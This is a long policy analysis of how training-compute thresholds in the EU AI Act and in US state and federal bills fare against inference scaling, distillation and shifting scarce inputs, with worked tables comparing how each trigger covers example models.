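OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A training compute threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

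Most language models before late 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on later training. Epoch AI says the tenfold estimate is rough, relies on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

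OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, this would have required more experiments and more high-quality training tasks than the company had time for while rivals were gaining on it. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL environments and RL for science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base model. If so, counting only pretraining compute would have given the same figure for 18 months of OpenAI's flagship models.

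The problem extended beyond OpenAI. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so most of these models were below about 6 × 10^25. That is under the American threshold of 10^26, although many would have been above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best models from other companies.

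GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI expected that GPT-6 would probably use more than either. It also notes that its comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it probably spent more on developing GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Development spending, used as the threshold metric, would have shown an increase even though training compute fell.

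### More computation for each answer

A developer or user can improve a model's performance without changing its parameters by giving it more computation for each task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes between using that computation in sequence and in parallel.

In sequential scaling, a model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Each new token can build on earlier ones, so the model can divide a hard problem into steps, notice mistakes and try other approaches. In parallel scaling, the model attempts the task many times and one result is selected. This works best when results are easy to check, as with a program that passes or fails its tests. Without a reliable check, a user can take the most common answer or have another model score the answers, but the gains from either method tend to level off with more attempts.

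Software can also improve results without adding to training compute by running many copies of a model as agents that divide up a project, use tools and check one another's work. Part of the improvement then comes from the design of the surrounding system. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind essay cites Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to programming tools, as an example, and notes that o3 scores much higher with tools than without them.

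A developer can use extra computation when running a model to get better output, then train a new model on that output. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls this "inference-during-training". Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) finds that this is getting cheaper. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a median of about 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Public data do not show whether companies are repeating the cycle to produce ever stronger models.

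### The exchange rate

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, examined several techniques and estimated that a developer could cut training compute by about a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times more compute in inference.

Ruiloba Portilla tested this on newer models by grouping public benchmark results by training compute and number of tokens used. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute substitute for one order of training compute. The two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders, and the difference in operations is probably smaller still because smaller models use fewer operations per token. Both 1.2 and 1.4 fall within the 2023 range.

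How much a model gains from using more tokens varies with the task. OpenAI released two open models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer service.

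Inference compute can replace the most training compute in mathematics and coding, because a computer can often check the answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that in these fields, five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. On such tasks, a model trained with 10^22 to 10^23 operations could match one trained with 10^26. This is especially worrying for cybersecurity, since an attacker can often find out whether an exploit works by running it.

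For most other tasks, training and inference compute can be traded over a much smaller range. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says that the trade usually works over a few orders of magnitude at most. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. These data cover few benchmarks, mostly in science and mathematics, and many of the training figures are estimates.

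### A hundred times the normal budget

A developer could train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations and also teach it to reason at length. Generating a token would take about two operations per parameter, so a normal answer of 10,000 tokens would take 8.1 × 10^15 operations. A million tokens, generated either in one long chain of reasoning or in 100 attempts, would take 100 times as many operations, or 8.1 × 10^17.

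The table shows how much training compute a model would need to perform as well on a normal budget. The last column gives the figures if the gains stop after the first tenfold increase.

| Orders of inference per order of training | Equivalent training compute at 100 times the budget | If gains stop at 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

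In every case, a model well below the American threshold performs like one above it. At a rate of 1.4, the larger budget has the same effect as increasing training compute about 27-fold, or as three years of algorithmic progress at threefold per year.

The larger budget is also cheap for someone who needs only a few answers. If the chips run at 10% of their rated speed, a million-token answer takes about 2.3 H100-hours and costs $6 at the October 2026 transaction price, so a criminal who wants 100 answers would pay about $600. Training a model with 27 times as much compute would cost about $2.3 billion at the same hourly price, and a company would have to sell hundreds of millions of these answers before the larger model paid for itself.

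A simple sum of training and inference compute would not capture the effect of inference on capability. A single million-token answer uses about a fifty-millionth of the operations in the training run, but may improve the result as much as a training run 27 times the size.

Raising inference budgets weakens a law aimed at the leading models of the day less than one aimed at an absolute level of danger. The developer of a larger model can also raise its budget a hundredfold, and Ruiloba Portilla's evidence suggests that the larger model will stay ahead. But if a high budget puts a particular toxin or cyberattack within the smaller model's reach, that model is dangerous even though the larger one is more capable.

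### What a test score leaves out

Capability tests have the same problem, because a model's score depends on how much inference compute it uses. In the OpenAI results that Ord studied, 100 times as much inference raised the score on AIME from around 20% to around 80%. A law with a threshold of 50% would cover or exempt the same model depending on how much inference compute the tester allowed.

The number of tokens a test needs to allow also changes over time. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. A test limited to 5 million tokens would have shown that GPT-5.2 could reach this score, but it would have understated what o4-mini could do.

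Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first succeeds at it would cost $500 two years later. Evaluators who dismiss a dangerous result because no attacker could afford it may be right for only a year or two.

### Bringing inference into the law

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) reviews three threshold regimes: the EU AI Act's presumption, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and Britain's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI. All three base their thresholds on training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference. The American state laws, which the survey leaves out, also define frontier models by the number of operations used to train them.

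Lawmakers could change the measure in several ways, each of which requires regulators to observe something different.

| Remedy | What regulators would have to observe |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of logarithms | Training compute and the operations used on each task |
| Lower training threshold for reasoning models | Training compute and whether the developer trained the model to reason at length |
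| Total computing capacity | The chips a company owns or rents, and what it uses them for |
| Tests at high budgets | Scores at several budgets, with the tools and number of attempts |

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose the weighted sum, which they call straightforward but imperfect:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b set how much training and inference compute count relative to each other. If one order of magnitude of training compute is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute, a is 1 and b is about 0.71. A model trained with 10^26 operations that uses 10^16 operations per answer then scores 26 + 0.71 × 16, or 37.4, which could serve as the threshold. The model in the example above scores 36.9 on its normal inference budget and 38.3 on the larger one.

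A law using this formula would have to specify whether inference compute means the operations for one task or for all users together. Only the figure per task makes sense, because the total would give a popular chatbot a high score for answering millions of easy questions. The formula also doesn't limit how much inference compute can raise a model's score. GPT-3 would cross the threshold if it used about 90 million tokens on an answer, though no one should expect it to match a model trained with 10^26 operations.

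Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a related rule that converts only unusually heavy inference compute into its training equivalent and adds that to the total. They acknowledge that the rule would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where inference can replace so much training compute. They also think developers might find it uneconomical to avoid a threshold by using more inference. That is plausible for a company serving millions of customers, but much less so for a user who wants a few answers.

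Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that both rules depend on how someone uses a model. The same downloaded model could be below the threshold on one person's computer and above it on another's. Cloud companies could record heavy use, but they would have to pick it out from vast numbers of automated requests. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries also intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training runs. Fifteen of the 20 methods Ansari examined for overseeing inference rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

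Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. Regulators would not have to measure use, because they would need only facts about training, which the developer already has. But most leading developers now build reasoning models, so the lower threshold would become the main one. At the October 2026 transaction price, 10^24 operations cost about $2 million, which many start-ups can afford. Such a threshold could reasonably trigger a notification or a short set of tests, but not an annual audit.

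Counting a company's total computing capacity would include both training and inference. Regulators could estimate it from chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity use. Executive Order 14110 set a similar threshold for individual clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. But capacity is a poor guide to the computation behind any one answer. If both ran at a tenth of their rated speed, a cluster at that threshold could produce about a million answers of a million tokens each per day, and a single server with eight H100s could produce 100 of them in a little over a day. A capacity threshold would identify companies able to run enormous numbers of agents, but miss a small group working on one attack.

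Capacity also covers much more than finished models. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A given amount of hardware can also support a growing number of agents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A fixed capacity threshold would therefore correspond to more agents every year.

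Testing at high budgets comes closest to measuring the danger and does not require anyone to monitor users. It shares the other weaknesses of capability tests, including dependence on the developer's cooperation, but the cost is manageable where a computer can score the answers. At $6 a task, attempting 400 tasks would cost about $2,500 for one attempt each and about $125,000 for 50. Testers should report scores at several budgets so that regulators can tell whether performance is still rising at the highest one. If costs fall as fast as Epoch AI estimates, a test meant to stay valid for a year should use a budget five to ten times what a likely attacker could afford on the day of the test.

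## The same models under every metric, and a change in the scarce input

The same model can be classified differently depending on whether the metric is training compute, cost, company size or capability. The table below applies seven triggers to five cases. It assumes that every developer sells its model in the EU, California and New York, and that SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act are all in force as written. "Covered" means the developer has duties because of that model. The capability column shows whether the model has crossed a published threshold for dangerous biological or cyber abilities.

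Two of the cases are invented. A small company uses 6 × 10^24 operations to train the distilled model and another 10^24 to generate private training data from a rival's teacher model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The laboratory trains one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, earns $10 million a year and spends $800 million a year on AI.

| Case | Figures behind the row | EU presumption | SB 53, frontier developer | SB 53, large developer | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | Capability test |
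|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP and $490 million | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, probably top tier | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-R1 with its base model, V3 | Estimated 2 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | No known public compute figure; OpenAI's own cyber rating | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Covered |
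| Small distilled model | Invented | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the teacher's developer made it | Not covered | Unknown |
| Funded laboratory with little revenue | Invented | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, lowest tier | Unknown |

### How firm the rows are

xAI has not released the figures behind the Grok 4 row. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what xAI disclosed about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far it scaled up, and warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Epoch AI puts the total at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest known training run as of July 2026. Taken together, the two estimates imply that the chips achieved 57% of their rated speed, well above the 38% to 43% that Meta achieved with Llama. If half the hours went to pretraining at 25% and half to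 reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would be only 1.5 × 10^26. That is still above the American line, but not by much.

It is more certain that the run exceeds the $100 million cost threshold. At about $2 per chip-hour the run cost $490 million, and the price would have to drop below $0.41 for the total to fall under $100 million.

Grok 4's tier under the FRONTIER Act is a guess, though some evidence supports it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. At the full rate, the rent alone would pass the top tier's $5 billion revenue test in a little over four months. The two sites held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025. At $40,000 each, these would have cost $22 billion, and xAI would pass the $10 billion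 spending test if slightly less than half of that counted as development.

The total in the DeepSeek row is also an estimate, but a firmer one. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, on H800 chips rated at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, the chips would have performed just under 10^25 operations. DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, which raises the maximum to 1.5 × 10^25, but no developer gets near the rated speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that H800s reach 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pretraining, so V3 probably took between 1.5 and 5.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, the experimental version of R1, added about a fifth. With that included, the whole range is still below the EU threshold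 unless DeepSeek understated its chip-hours.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a compute figure for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that the next flagship would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, so Astra is very likely above 10^25 and probably above 10^26, though this rests on a forecast made a year before the release. The basic transparency report required by California's law does not have to include training compute. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. OpenAI's size is not in doubt, since it spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 according to media reports that Epoch AI cites. All the "unknown" cells in Astra's row are due to the missing compute figure.

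### Why the triggers disagree

Astra is the only one of the five cases marked as covered by the capability test, and OpenAI made that judgment itself. If Astra had needed fewer than 10^26 operations, as some strong models did in 2025, all the American triggers would have missed a model that its own developer rates as Critical for cyberattacks. xAI and DeepSeek have not applied OpenAI's scale to their models. Grok 4 and R1 probably fall short of its cyber levels, because they were released in July and January 2025, and OpenAI did not treat any of its own models as High for cyber until February 2026. A biological threshold could give a different answer. Since no statute sets a score, even a full set of benchmark results would not determine whether the capability test covers these models.

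Every input trigger covers Grok 4 and none covers R1. This agreement can make input tests look better than they are, because the triggers measure nearly the same thing. A run that uses 100 times as much compute as another will normally cost more, and a company that can pay for it will normally be larger. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that R1 is safe to leave out.

The distilled model meets some triggers but not others, for a different reason. It uses 3% of its teacher's compute, as DistilBERT did in an early demonstration of distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities, though it was a small language model tested on much simpler tasks than those that worry legislators. Six of the seven triggers do not depend on where a model's abilities came from. The original RAISE Act's trigger does, but its duties would not have applied to a company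 this small.

SB 1047 came closer to covering models like this than its compute test alone would have. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also applied to "derivatives" of a covered model, including copies modified without fine-tuning or combined with other software. A pruned copy, with some parameters deleted, would probably have counted, but a distilled student would not, because it is a new set of parameters rather than a copy. Although the teacher's developer would have had to assess whether its model could help create "another covered model", a student this small could never be one. The New York State Senate bill required a similar assessment for "another frontier model", a term that included many distilled models. A frontier developer would therefore have had to consider whether its model could help create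 a distilled one, even when the company doing the distilling had no duties.

The laws differ most in how they treat the laboratory with little revenue. Its run costs $228 million at the October 2026 transaction price, so SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would impose their full duties on it, which under the RAISE Act included a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would impose only their lightest duties because its revenue is so low. Whether the run meets the cost tests also depends on the date of the prices used. At the prices Epoch AI used for Grok 4, 10^26 operations cost about $98 million and this run would cost $118 million, which would barely meet the tests. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, it would cost $84 million and meet neither.

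### What a scarce input does to a metric

The binding input at a given time is the one whose scarcity most limits progress. It matters for thresholds because a metric separates strong models from weak ones only if developers differ in what it measures and those differences affect how capable their models are.

Suppose a model's capability depends on its training compute (C) multiplied by the quality of its developer's methods and data (A). If C and A vary independently among developers, the correlation between compute and capability, both on logarithmic scales, is:

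correlation = σ_C / √(σ_C² + σ_A²)

Here σ_C and σ_A are the spreads among developers in compute and in methods and data, respectively, measured in orders of magnitude. If the spread is 1 for compute and 0.3 for methods and data, the correlation is 0.96. If the spread in compute shrinks to 0.3 and the spread in methods and data grows to 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.51. These numbers are illustrative, and assuming independence understates the correlation if the companies with the most chips also attract the best researchers.

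Power, chips and money affect C because a developer needs all three to produce computation. Data and research ideas affect A. A shortage of power therefore affects a law based on training compute very differently from a shortage of ideas, even if both slow the industry equally.

Evidence on what is scarce in late 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI's May analysis describes tight compute supply and a rise of about 30% in chip-hour prices during the year. The Week's *Data centers*, from October, reports shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data-center capacity may arrive in the near term. Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that demand for AMD's products exceeded supply and that Micron had already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027. A November column from Barron's,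 reprinted as Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom*, argues that the constraint has moved from equipment and energy to capital and politics. The column misnames AMD's chief executive, so its details should be treated with some caution, but it lists several large financings that support the claim about capital.

These accounts disagree more about why compute is scarce than about whether it is. They give little sign that ideas or data are the main limit today, since companies with no good use for more compute would not bid up its price. However, part of the demand for compute comes from serving customers, and that part is not evidence about what limits training.

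### If power, chips or money is scarce

When power is scarce, training compute stays linked to capability because only chips with electricity can train models, but metrics based on owning chips become less closely linked to it. The Week quotes a Bloomberg columnist's warning that AI companies could end up with more chips than their working data centers can hold. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, chips bought for training seem to count as development spending when the company pays for them, so a developer could move up a tier because of chips still sitting in a warehouse.

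A power shortage would not keep many developers below a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, which works out to 62 for every 10^26 operations. A one-gigawatt site could supply those 62 gigawatt-hours in under three days. Scarcity would mainly limit the size of the largest run and the number of runs. According to Epoch AI, a very large data center typically takes one to three years to build, and Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, may take four or five. In a power-limited industry, regulators could therefore tell from planned electrical capacity, years in advance, who could train the largest models.

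If chips are the limiting input, both training compute and computing capacity remain informative, as long as the law attributes chips to the company using them rather than to their owner. A rule based on ownership would have attributed the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1 to xAI while Anthropic was using them. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers.

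A shortage raises prices, which makes the cost of a run a less reliable metric. Repeating Grok 4's run at the October 2026 transaction price would cost $674 million instead of $490 million. Scarcity also does little to limit the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of rated speed, a 90-day run of that size needs about 32,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were operating at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls its estimates of each laboratory's compute use more tentative than its usual work, but the conclusion would hold even if the world total were half as large.

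Company size works best as a metric when money is the scarce input. If investors stopped funding laboratories that have no sales, the companies able to train the largest models would be those that could pay from their own income, and revenue would become a fair guide to who they are. Signs of such a shortage appeared in autumn 2026. Mint's column reports that the chief executive of Nebius described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed", and that bonds issued by CoreWeave in September were trading at 67 cents on the dollar. Microsoft, by contrast, still had positive free cash flow after $45 billion in quarterly capital spending, and sold $25 billion of debt the day after reporting its results.

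When capital is plentiful, revenue loses that link, because a laboratory can spend billions before it has a customer. The revenue condition in the FRONTIER Act would therefore do the least harm when funding is scarce, since few laboratories like the one in the table could survive, and the most in a boom. Training compute works in either case. The effect of a dollar threshold for each run is harder to predict. Less investment could reduce demand and lower chip rental prices, allowing larger runs to fall under the threshold, but the column predicts that a slower buildout would give cloud companies more power to raise prices.

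### If data is scarce

A widely used scaling law, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, shows why compute would lose its link to capability. It treats a model's loss as a fixed minimum plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the data grow. If the amount of useful data cannot grow, doubling the number of parameters still doubles the compute but reduces only the term that depends on the model's size. Two developers who each used 10^26 operations could then have models that differ greatly in capability if one had, say, a large private collection of expert-written problems.

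Development spending would hold up better, because it includes what a company pays people to write data. But it would miss data a company gets from its own users at no extra cost, which might be the most valuable kind.

Developers can also use compute to generate training data. Generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, and Moonshot used models to create training environments for Kimi K2, including the tasks, the tools and the rules for marking answers. The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so its measure would track capability somewhat better than pretraining compute alone. It would still understate the capability of a model that learned from a much stronger one. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges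 from Claude. When data is the limit, access to another company's model can matter as much as a large budget, and a capability test is the only trigger in the table that would reflect the resulting gain in capability.

### If ideas are scarce

Suppose two developers each train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at the same cost and in companies of the same size. One has secret methods that make its training nine times as efficient, equal to two years of progress at threefold a year. The other would need about 1.1 × 10^27 operations to build an equivalent model, yet every input trigger would treat the two alike. If the more efficient developer used only 9 × 10^25 operations, its model would still be much stronger than the other's, but the American laws would not cover it.

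How likely this is depends partly on whether developers need a lot of compute to find better methods. If they do, the companies with the most chips will also have the best ideas, and compute will remain somewhat useful as a guide. Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations suggests that developers have needed little. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, or one 2.5-millionth of the American threshold. The experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations, took about 6 × 10^20. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, needed almost no operations but did need hardware capable of 5 × 10^16 a second, equal to about 50 H100s. An operation count would miss work like ZeRO even if it included research.

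Barnett's count of published experiments leaves out failed experiments, later tests of whether a method works at large scale, everything companies keep secret, and improvements to reinforcement learning.

Company accounts suggest that the omitted work is expensive. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with three developers' total spending on research and development compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of dollars, and the shares of operations may be different because research probably uses chips less efficiently than final runs do. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, whose compute Denain and Wu had to estimate. Without MiniMax's video models, the figure falls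 to about 12%.

Finding an idea can therefore cost far more than using it. A metric based on development spending would identify the companies that pay for large programs of experiments, including one whose final run stayed below 10^26. It would miss a follower that learned which methods work from publications, rumors or a leader's outputs, and a small team with a cheap and original method, as the transformer once was.

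The compute needed to develop new ideas is also rising. Barnett found that the operations used grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold, both faster than the roughly 1.3-fold annual gain in computing performance per dollar. If those trends continued to 2028, the median innovation that uses a measurable amount of compute would take 10^24 operations, and the median hardware would equal about 1,000 H100s. Many start-ups could still obtain that much. But a laboratory that tried 100 such ideas to find one that works would use 10^26 operations on research alone, and a count of the final training run would include none of them.

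## Combining metrics and revising them

Each metric's reliability depends on which input is scarce, and each misses different models. Most frontier laws therefore combine two or more tests, and some also let an official or agency change the thresholds later.

A law that combines two tests can cover only models that meet both, or any model that meets either. In a hypothetical set of 200 models, 20 are dangerous. A compute test covers 18 of the dangerous models and 42 of the harmless ones. A company-size test covers 15 of the dangerous models and 30 of the harmless ones.

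| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered | Dangerous share of covered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 18 | 2 | 42 | 30% |
| Company size alone | 15 | 5 | 30 | 33% |
| Both tests | 14 | 6 | 12 | 54% |
| Either test | 19 | 1 | 60 | 24% |

Regulating only models that meet both tests exempts 30 harmless models that compute alone would cover, but it also misses four more dangerous ones. Regulating models that meet either test covers one more dangerous model than compute alone, along with 18 more harmless ones.

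The choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to cover a harmless one. If missing one is k times as bad, the cost of a rule is:

cost = k × dangerous models missed + harmless models covered

The total loss is 2k + 42 for compute alone, 6k + 12 for requiring both tests, and k + 60 for accepting either. Requiring both therefore gives the lowest loss when k is below 7.5, accepting either does when k is above 18, and compute alone does in between. A cheap duty such as notification has a high k, which favors a broad rule, while an annual audit has a lower k, which favors a narrow one.

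The state laws follow this logic, since compute alone triggers their lighter duties, while the heavier ones also depend on revenue. SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act instead required a newly trained model to meet both a compute and a cost threshold before even the lightest duties applied.

A second test helps less when its errors overlap with those of the first. If compute and company size were unrelated among the 180 harmless models, only about seven would meet both tests. In the example, 12 do, because large companies tend to train large models. If every harmless model that met the size test also met the compute test, requiring both would still cover 30 harmless models. A capability test complements compute better than company size does because its errors have different causes.

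CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study that proposes making a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it, a further ground for the EU's systemic-risk duties. The duties would then apply to more providers, and regulators would need expertise in harms such as bias and misinformation. Those harms grow with the number of users, which has little to do with compute, so a compute test is unlikely to detect them.

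### A cheap gate followed by a test

Heim and Koessler favor using an easily measured metric to decide which developers must run capability tests, and the test results to decide which of them must adopt costly safeguards.

Suppose developers must test the 60 models that meet the compute threshold in the example, and the heavy duties apply only to models those tests flag as dangerous. If the tests identify 16 of the 18 dangerous models and wrongly flag four of the 42 harmless ones, the duties fall on 20 models. Requiring both compute and company size puts those duties on 26 models, only 14 of them dangerous. The two-stage design therefore covers two more dangerous models and eight fewer harmless ones, but it requires testing all 60.

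It still misses four dangerous models. Two of them were tested and passed. Their developers have notified the regulator, which can ask for new tests when better methods or larger inference budgets become available. The other two are below the gate, so nobody has to test them, however good the tests are. Their developers probably found a way to gain ability with little compute, such as distilling a rival's model. As such methods spread, the number of dangerous models below the gate will grow.

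If meeting either the compute or the company-size threshold were enough to require testing, developers would have to test 79 models and, at the same accuracy, would identify about 17 of the dangerous ones. That is 19 more models to test for about one more dangerous model found, which is reasonable only where the tests are cheap.

### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

The EU's rule starts from training compute and allows corrections in both directions. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but under Article 52 its developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on the criteria in Annex XIII.

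In the invented example, suppose the developers of 30 of the 42 harmless models persuade the Commission to exempt them. The rule then covers 12 harmless models, the same number as a law that requires both tests, but it covers 18 dangerous models rather than 14. That advantage disappears if the Commission also accepts bad arguments from the developers of four dangerous models.

The exception is narrow, because the developer has to point to specific characteristics of its model. A film studio with a video model has an easy case. An ordinary language model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations that has fallen two years behind the leaders is a less clear case. It no longer matches the most advanced models, but being old is not obviously a specific characteristic. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that experts including the computer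 scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted the EU to revise the threshold and add a rebuttal mechanism, presumably because they thought the existing exception did too little.

Timing is another difficulty. Under Article 52, a developer presents its arguments with its notification, which is due within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. In a study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that developers usually know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins. At that point the developer has no model to test and can offer only predictions. They propose one notification when the developer commits the computing power, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final. If developers could also make their case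 at the later stages, they could support it with test results.

Rebuttal and designation also rely on different people to find the errors. Developers have a good reason to contact the Commission about a harmless model above the line, but not about a dangerous model below it. This is an argument for a low line with a workable rebuttal, since developers will point out models that it wrongly covers. However, every rebuttal takes up regulators' time, and a start-up may not want to pay lawyers to prove that its model is ordinary.

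### Who may move a line

| Law or bill | Who can change the line | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up or down | When necessary to reflect the state of the art |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature, after recommendations from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Recommendations every year |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years |
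| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Congress, after a proposal from the Secretary of Energy | Up or down | No fixed schedule reported |

The EU has the most flexible arrangement. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when technological change makes this necessary. The Commission adopts a delegated act itself, and the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The article lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons for a change but does not specify whether the thresholds should rise or fall.

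SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how simple the definitions are, whether developers can determine their status before training, and whether outsiders can verify that status. Only the legislature can act on the department's advice.

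The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give Congress the final say on changes to its threshold. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which needs the same votes as an ordinary law. The caution is understandable, because a company that released a covered model without taking part in government testing would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But Congress had passed no law regulating the developers of frontier models by the autumn of 2026, and the testing program would run for seven years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the compute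 needed for a given ability would fall about 2,200-fold over those seven years.

### A power that only goes up

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level best suited to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not. The Under Secretary must take into account better algorithms and hardware, changes in training costs, inflation and the effect on the companies concerned. The goal is sensible, but the bill only allows the Under Secretary to raise thresholds, not to lower one that is too high.

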